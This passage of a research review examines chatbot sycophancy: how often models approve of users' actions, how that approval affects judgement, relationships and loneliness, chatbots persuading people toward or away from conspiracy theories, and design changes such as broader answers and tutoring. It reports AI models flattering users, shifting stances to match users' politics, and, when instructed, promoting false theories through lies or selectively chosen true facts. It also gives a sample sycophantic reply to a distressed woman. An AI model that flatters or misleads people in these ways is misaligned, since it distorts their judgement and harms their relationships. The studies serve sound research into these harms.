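Companies also differ in how much their chatbots adapt to a user's politics. Timoneda's (2026) *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* covers 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk and then asked one of six systems for its opinion. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT moved towards each user's view, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no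 one else, though it didn't adopt the conservatives' views. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

All six systems accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of them kept the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of who was asking. This is some of the strongest evidence that design matters, because users who followed the same script got different treatment depending on the company. A model's tendency to agree can also change between versions. Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion, but the newer Grok 4.3 did not.

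Users also have some control over design. ChatGPT lets people choose a style such as Friendly and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI had argued earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality can't suit everyone. Turning up the warmth is better evidence that someone wanted a warm chatbot than accepting the default is. But they may get more agreement than they wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, though a setting may not have the same effect as training.

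### Whether companies are seeking engagement

Critics often suspect that companies make chatbots agreeable to keep people using them. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy increases use, while users bear most of the risks. OpenAI does track usage patterns as well as ratings in its trials before a launch, and in April 2025 the company gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts.

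OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and Anthropic says Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement". Such statements are easy to make, but some of the companies' actions are stronger evidence that they mean it. OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked, and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user numbers look good. Anthropic published unflattering figures about its own product and tried to improve them.

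These actions don't settle the matter either. OpenAI corrected the update only after releasing it to everyone, and it gave up little by retiring a model that 0.1% of users choose each day. The company also says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That could be a sensible response to customers who found the new model cold, or it could be the same loop starting again with a different kind of feedback.

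It isn't clear that more flattery would keep people coming back. When Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, people were no more eager to use it again. A company can also end up with a sycophantic chatbot without wanting one, as in Cheng and Reshidi's model of users who double-check surprising answers. The GPT-4o episode fits this kind of explanation better than a plan to flatter people, although most of what we know about it comes from OpenAI. The companies have usage records that could show whether people return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, but they haven't published that comparison.

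## What agreement and comfort do to judgement and relationships

People are surer they were right in a quarrel, and less willing to make up, after one conversation with a chatbot that takes their side than after one with a chatbot that disapproves. Three weeks of talking to a chatbot that agrees with them seems to leave people slightly less satisfied with the company of others, though they spend just as much time with other people. The evidence on loneliness is mixed, and some of it points to practical use rather than comfort. Chatbots can also move people towards false beliefs or away from them.

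### How often models take the user's side

The best-known evidence on judgement is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues published in the journal *Science* in March 2026. They began by measuring how often 11 models from seven developers approved of what users had done or planned to do. The 11,587 messages were of three kinds:

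- General requests for advice (3,027). Human advisers approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- Posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly (2,000). The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models approved in 51% of cases.
- Statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work (6,560). The models approved in 47% of cases.

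Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was 0% by design and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. If so, the models affirmed users' actions about 87% of the time when giving general advice.

These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model explicitly approved or disapproved in 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice and 1,432 of its 6,560 replies about harmful acts. The 47% is therefore based on a minority of replies. According to the study's preprint, the human advice came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments. These advisers may be blunter than a friend. The models included the now-retired GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

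### What one conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma adapted from a forum post whose writer other users had blamed, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other (801 people) varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

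In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In all three experiments, people rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising. The table shows how the ratings of people who got approval differed from those of people who got disapproval.

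| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person in it. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

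People nevertheless rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the approving chatbot again for similar questions.

People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone made no clear difference to their judgement. Approval had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and many participants described approving chatbots as "fair" or "honest".

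The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If a chatbot assures the woman whose boyfriend cancelled their trip that anyone would have read his private messages, she may never consider how he would feel about it.

The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, and its effects were the smallest. It also measured only what people intended to do, minutes after the conversation. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly because people's views of these can still change. The effect could be weaker in a ten-year feud.

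It is also unclear whether the people in the live chat should have apologised. Nobody had heard the other side of their quarrels, and someone who did nothing wrong loses little by becoming less willing to apologise. This objection is weaker for the imagined conflicts, since the forum had blamed the original writers, but people find it easier to admit fault for something they haven't done.

### Does agreement harden people, or does criticism soften them?

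The biggest problem with these experiments is that they compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval. A gap between the two groups could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had no neutral group because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The approving chatbot in the live chat endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment comes close to comparing an ordinary chatbot of the time with an unusually critical one. It suggests that ordinary chatbots could have done more to make people reconsider, even if they weren't making anyone more stubborn.

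A further study by Ibrahim and colleagues seems to contradict the *Science* results. They had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either an agreeing chatbot or a neutral one. After one conversation, people who got agreement didn't blame the other person more and were no worse at considering that person's perspective.

The findings may conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. The woman could decide she was right to be upset without blaming her boyfriend any more than before, perhaps because she thinks it was a misunderstanding. She might then see no need to apologise for shouting at him. But feeling in the right and blaming the other person usually go together, so a large effect on one should show up to some extent in the other.

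The effect in the live chat was fairly large, at roughly d = 0.6 judging by its confidence interval. If Ibrahim and colleagues split their participants evenly between the two chatbots, they had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17, so they are unlikely to have missed a similarly large effect on blame by chance.

The different comparisons explain more. In the live chat, people rated their own conduct about 5.2 out of 7 on average after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If a neutral conversation had produced an average of 5.1, a study comparing approval with disapproval would correctly find a difference of about one point, while a study comparing approval with neutrality would correctly find almost none.

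Agreement could still be harmful. If people take neutral replies as approval, both of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots could have hardened people's views by the same amount. Testing this would require a comparison group who thought about their conflict for ten minutes without a chatbot. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, agreement made people's political views more extreme. Something similar could well happen in personal quarrels, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

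### Three weeks of agreement

Agreement might also affect how people get on with those close to them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' third study, 592 people described a situation they wanted advice on and named someone they would normally ask. They discussed the situation with either the agreeing or the neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go.

People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expected that making the other person understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person they named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

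These effects on expectations are small, and the researchers didn't check how any real conversations went. Feeling that she has talked enough may even be good for the woman, if she then goes to bed instead of ringing a third friend. But a friend may know things that a chatbot can't, such as that her boyfriend has just lost his job.

In the three-week study, researchers randomly gave 1,364 participants an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Each week, those with a chatbot also rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to it and to the people close to them.

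By the end, people in the agreeing group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between these was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). This shift was linked to feeling understood by the chatbot, not to feeling more certain about their problems.

People in the agreeing group were also less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but they didn't spend less time with other people (d = −0.03).

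Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the agreeing chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by those around them than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the agreeing group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to feel understood, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction itself. For example, a bad week with friends would probably make someone feel both less satisfied and less understood.

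The difference in satisfaction is small, equivalent to about one person in five giving a score one point lower, and both groups were well above the middle of the scale. The team had also registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main one. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so we can't tell from the weekly ratings whether the agreeing chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

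Compared with the neutral group, people who got agreement didn't become less intellectually humble, feel significantly less understood by other people, or rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. Their mood was no better or worse over the three weeks. The main effects weren't concentrated among people with few friends or those who already trusted AI, so they don't seem to be a problem only for vulnerable people.

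Three weeks is a short time in a friendship. Small effects could add up over years, or people could get used to the chatbot's agreement and stop comparing their friends with it.

### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to Phang and colleagues, the team recruited 2,539 people and 981 finished.

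The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people got a daily prompt on a personal topic, such as a treasured memory. Others got one on an impersonal topic, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything.

These random assignments had very small effects. People with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (β = 0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (β = −0.06). People who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed (β = −0.03 and −0.04) and less dependent (β = −0.07 and −0.11). Few people would notice changes this small, whether the figures are points on the questionnaires' scales or standard deviations.

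Even these results don't purely reflect random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT. The assigned version affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users, which could make text look worse than it is.

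The trial's most worrying finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. But people chose how long to chat, so these are only correlations. Someone whose partner leaves them in the second week may well become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

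"Heavy use" was also fairly light in this trial. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours every night.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that this could reflect holidays or the time of year, since every participant had a chatbot. The trial also didn't vary how much ChatGPT agreed with people, so it can't show whether agreement makes them lonely.

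A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to comparing chatbot use with no use. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with the length randomly assigned. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

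Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also interacted with others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial, by 0.16 standard deviations, though their general emotional state was no better.

This is weak evidence against seeking comfort from chatbots, because 84% of the participants said they mostly used ChatGPT to get things done. When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% described turning to other people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Even asking ChatGPT about refunds might therefore leave the woman with less company, if she would otherwise have rung her father.

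Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for two weeks, and some may have made a special effort to see friends. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but that can't rule out every difference between those who stayed and those who left. The effect on loneliness was small enough for these problems to matter.

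Evidence on companion apps is also mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, but this doesn't establish the cause.

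### When a chatbot argues with the user

Chatbots can talk people out of beliefs they have held for years, so the harm from agreement is easier to avoid than it would be if people refused to listen to anything else. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) demonstrated this with Americans who described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to each person's own evidence. A control group discussed something unrelated.

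Belief, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another, a drop of about a fifth. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment two months later, the effect hadn't faded. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

These figures predate September 2026, when the researchers released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the overall reduction is still about 20%.

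The effect seems to have come mainly from the factual content of the replies, according to ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, as Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots persuade people because they have the truth on their side. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. They allowed the model to lie except where noted in the table.

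| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The exception was GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

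On average, most of the models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as they could lower it, but very large changes were more often towards disbelief. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

The results don't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because these models had instructions to persuade. But they help explain why agreement can be hard to resist. The participants already half-believed their theories, with an average starting belief of about 55 in the first experiment, so a model that argued for a theory was partly agreeing with them. In the experiments where GPT-4o could lie, people rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory, and they found it more cooperative but no more biased.

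Requiring accurate arguments didn't make the models harmless either. GPT-4o still raised belief somewhat under that requirement, apparently by choosing true facts that hinted at a false conclusion. If the woman half-suspects that her boyfriend is seeing someone else, a chatbot could strengthen her suspicion in the same way, just by listing true facts about how people who cheat tend to behave.

The new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least straight away. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In everyday life, though, someone misled by a chatbot may never get a correction.

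In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to publish it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

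## Which design changes lead users towards learning

Changing a chatbot looks more promising so far than asking people to use it differently as a way to help them learn more from it, especially when the change takes no extra effort from the user. When students had to consult an AI tutor themselves, most seldom did.

### Asking people to correct their own searches

Leung and Urminsky found that slanted search terms can shift people's beliefs, so they tested whether people could correct for this themselves. In one study, 130 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and health, then searched Google in their own words. Half had to search a second time. The second search didn't weaken the link between people's original and final beliefs, as it should have if they had noticed that their first results were one-sided. The correlation was 0.58 after one search and 0.73 after two, though that difference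 could easily be due to chance.

In another study, researchers told 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked them how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. Some answered this question before searching. Others answered it only after rating their beliefs, when it could no longer affect the ratings.

| When people considered the opposite search | Rating after searching for benefits | Rating after searching for risks | Gap |
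|---|---|---|---|
| After rating their beliefs | 5.16 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| Before searching | 4.76 | 3.89 | 0.87 |

Considering the question first cut the gap roughly in half, a decent result for one question, but the remaining gap was still sizeable (about d = 0.6, judging by the test statistics). The researchers also asked the question at the right moment, whereas someone worrying about a rash at home would have to remember to ask it.

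### Giving broader answers by default

Leung and Urminsky then built their own search engine and chatbot. People typed their own queries, but some unknowingly got broader information than they had asked for.

In the first of these studies, 333 people looked up caffeine and saw ten Google results for their own search term, for health benefits, for health risks, or for both. People who saw the benefits ended up with the most favourable view of caffeine, followed by those who saw both. Those who saw the risks or the results of their own search had the least favourable views.

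Three further studies compared an ordinary system with a broader one:

| Broader system | Topic | People | Average belief with the ordinary system | Average belief with the broader system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine showing positive and negative results | Age and thinking ability | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Search engine alternating the person's own results with balanced ones | Caffeine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
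| Chatbot giving a balanced answer | Age and thinking ability | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of caffeine, or of how thinking changes with age. The test statistics imply effects of about d = 0.42, 0.31 and 0.39. Both versions of the chatbot ran on ChatGPT and answered the person's own question in up to about 250 words. The ordinary version was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the broader version was instructed to cover pros, cons and several perspectives.

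These results suggest that many users were open to other evidence, because broader answers would have made little difference if people had ignored everything that didn't fit their beliefs. The chatbot study also found no clear difference in how useful or relevant people considered the answers, though it was large enough to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as d = 0.2.

However, a change in a group's average doesn't show who changed their mind, or whether they moved closer to the truth. Some people who were already optimistic about ageing may have become more so. Leung and Urminsky expect broader answers to have less effect on people with strong views. They never directly compared a prompt to the user with a change to the system, so we can't say how much better the system changes work.

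How a system presents the other side seems to matter too. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky suggests that ChatGPT's mentions of the other side did little to offset slanted questions because they came as a caveat after several paragraphs. But on topics where Microsoft's Bing rewrote slanted queries as balanced ones, the user's wording no longer had an effect.

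Broader answers can also be worse. Someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need to know its height. Urminsky gives the example of a person who asks where Barack Obama was born and gets false claims from conspiracy websites along with the facts.

One way around this is to let users choose. In a survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. That is weak evidence that they would press it, since expressing interest takes no effort. Urminsky concedes that people might not use the button often, but thinks seeing it could still remind them that there isn't one true set of results.

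### Showing several viewpoints to people who distrust the mainstream

*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who believe in conspiracy theories would welcome a system that shows them other views. The study used Infobot, a simple chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream views, and four opposed climate action or described a hidden plot. People chose at least four headlines and read a short summary of each article.

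The first study compared 84 Americans who scored high on a general measure of conspiracy belief with 93 who scored low. The two groups held similar views on whether humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 23 people who believed climate conspiracy theories and 35 who didn't. Everyone rated Infobot on seven-point scales.

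| Rating of Infobot | General study: high belief | General study: low belief | Climate study: high belief | Climate study: low belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.48 | 4.39 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| Overall attitude | 5.98 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 5.19 |
| Intention to use | 5.86 | 4.05 | 6.09 | 4.91 |

The researchers had predicted that believers would trust Infobot less, but in both studies they trusted it more. In the general study, believers also chose mainstream articles about as often as the other group (55% and 57% of the time). But they spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles. On one, they spent 13 seconds, compared with 30 for the other group. They may have been skimming unwelcome information, but they also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, so some may have been faster or less interested readers.

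Dubey and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. They also had no one-sided chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell whether people trusted Infobot because it was balanced. Its introduction told participants that such chatbots offer "a balanced selection of news items", which may have increased their trust.

Conspiracy believers may have liked Infobot because it gave their views equal space, which is a problem when one side has stronger evidence. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, quotes Dubey's own warning that presenting two sides of climate change this way risks "a false equivalence". Costello and colleagues' chatbot instead argued against people's conspiracy theories and reduced their belief in them. A system that helps people learn should include evidence they didn't ask for and weight it according to its strength.

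### Asking about the user's situation before answering

A chatbot can also ask users for information instead of offering more. Doctors do this because patients don't always know which details matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models assessed written medical scenarios accurately. When ordinary people acted out the same scenarios with the models, performance fell by more than half, largely because people struggled to supply the necessary details.

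A Google team developed Wayfinding AI, a health chatbot that asks clarifying questions. In early interviews, people compared a version that asked questions for several turns before answering with one that answered immediately and then asked questions. Eight out of ten preferred the version that asked first. But when a later version gave longer answers with questions mixed in, only one person in ten directly answered them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The team then put the questions in the main chat and the best answer so far in a separate column.

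In the final study, 130 American adults discussed a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary Gemini model, in random order. Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary model. In direct comparisons, people found Wayfinding AI more helpful, better at understanding their goals and better suited to their situation. They had no clear preference for either on ease of use, efficiency or future topics.

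Clarifying questions could help people who have already settled on an explanation. If a man tells a chatbot that red wine gives him headaches, it could ask what he eats with the wine and how well he sleeps afterwards. His answers might point to a cause he hadn't considered. But Sayres and colleagues measured people's satisfaction, not whether they reached a better conclusion. The two chatbots also had different layouts, so the questions may not be the only reason people preferred one of them.

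Giving a model more information about a user could also make it more sycophantic, as Jain and Park found when they gave models background from earlier conversations. The effect probably depends largely on whether the chatbot asks for facts that could count against the user's explanation. If a user thinks wine gives them headaches, "What else was different on the evenings you had headaches?" is a better question than "How bad are the headaches that wine gives you?"

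### Tutors that question the student

Some chatbots have optional modes that guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT in *Introducing study mode* (July 29, 2025). It asks questions suited to the student's goal and skill level (Campus Technology, *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*, 2025). Anthropic had introduced a similar Learning Mode for Claude that April. At launch, ChatGPT's study mode relied on written instructions to the model, which OpenAI warned could make its behaviour inconsistent. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

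Some evidence supports withholding answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

But a tutor can help only if students use it, and Oreopoulos and Low's own trial shows how hard it can be to get them to. Over two years, they randomly assigned grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to use the practice website Khan Academy during daily remedial maths sessions. The site came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software.

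The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to what Khan Academy achieves without AI. The tutor may have added little, perhaps because students often practised without it. Of 563 students with detailed records in the second year, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days. Even in exercise sessions where they made a mistake, the median student asked for help or replied to the tutor only 17% of the time.

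Their messages were also mostly brief:

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that a short answer doesn't necessarily mean a student is bored, since the tutor's questions often call for one. But few students asked questions or explained their thinking.

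In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, easier to reach by having it open automatically, but the share of sessions in which students sent a message didn't detectably change. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, takes a more favourable view of the Tennessee trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He emphasises the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for students who took part for a full year. That is a useful result for a programme costing about $15 per student per year, but it is the effect of the whole programme, and Oreopoulos and Low attribute most of the gain to structured practice.

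Making the tutor's help part of the exercise may work better. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, ran a trial with more than 6,000 students in the same district. When students made a mistake, AI support made them more likely to get their next attempt right, although they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains came when the AI support was combined with a rule that students had to master a skill before moving on, but even these gains were only marginally significant.

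Teenagers who avoid extra maths differ from adults who hope to hear that they are right, but both groups can pass up an option that would teach them more. Making that option free won't necessarily change this.

### When people prefer the easier system

The main difficulty with all these designs is that people may rate a more challenging system lower or choose a different one. In Naveed and Fain's study, for example, people gave the accuracy-focused persona the lowest ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust.

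People may mind extra information and questions less than having a chatbot dispute their opinions. They found Leung and Urminsky's broader chatbot as useful as the ordinary one, and they liked being asked about their health. But the studies covered different topics, and each person who rated the broader chatbot had used only that version. Someone comparing the two side by side might prefer the ordinary chatbot's more direct answer.

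Participants in Sayres and colleagues' study thought Wayfinding AI was more helpful, but they weren't clearly more inclined to choose it next time. A better conversation may not be worth the extra typing to someone in a hurry.

This matters because the total benefit of a design depends on how often people use it:

total learning = learning per conversation × number of conversations

Suppose people learn three times as much per conversation from a demanding chatbot as from an ordinary one, but use it only a quarter as often. They would learn 75% as much in total (3 × 0.25). If they used it half as often, they would learn 50% more in total (3 × 0.5), but a company that looked only at usage would still reject it.

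Companies could instead measure what people know or can do a week later, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did. They can also reduce sycophancy without asking users to do anything, as Anthropic seems to have done when it retrained Claude on relationship scenarios. But users who dislike the result can still switch to a competitor.

### Comforting someone without endorsing a doubtful claim

A system can be warm and still help people learn. Suppose the woman whose boyfriend cancelled their trip types: "He cancelled two days before we were due to leave. I've been crying all evening. He obviously doesn't care about me, so I'm ending it tonight."

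A sycophantic chatbot might reply: "I'm so sorry. You deserve someone who puts you first, and cancelling this late shows that you aren't a priority for him. Trust your instincts. Walking away tonight would be an act of self-respect."

A better reply might be, "I'm so sorry. You were looking forward to this, and it makes sense that you're hurt. But I can't tell from one cancelled trip whether he cares about you. Did he say why he cancelled, and has he done this kind of thing before? If you want to end it, you can still do that tomorrow, when you've had some sleep."

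Both replies are warm and accept that she is hurt. In the sycophantic reply, the chatbot treats the cancellation as proof that he doesn't care about her and uses it to support a decision that may be hard to undo. In the better reply, it explains what information is missing and asks her for it. Her answers could also strengthen her case. If he has cancelled four trips without explanation, the chatbot should agree that she has good reason to doubt him.

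Nobody has tested this pair, but experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues support the approach. Approval swayed people's judgement and a warm tone didn't clearly do so, which suggests that a chatbot can stay warm without giving unwarranted approval. People often take neutral replies as approval, so the better reply says openly that the evidence is insufficient. It says this in the middle because a caveat at the end may have little effect, and the whole reply is short enough that she is unlikely to miss the questions.

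She might still prefer the sycophantic reply. Someone who has been crying all evening may find even a gentle "I can't tell" disappointing.

The better reply wouldn't suit every situation. If she had written that her boyfriend threatens her, advice to wait until morning could be dangerous, and the chatbot should ask whether she is safe. If she asks every night whether he loves her, another kind and careful answer could keep her coming back for reassurance. The chatbot might then do better to stop weighing the evidence, point out that she has asked this several times, acknowledge how hard the uncertainty is, and suggest that she talk to him or to a therapist.
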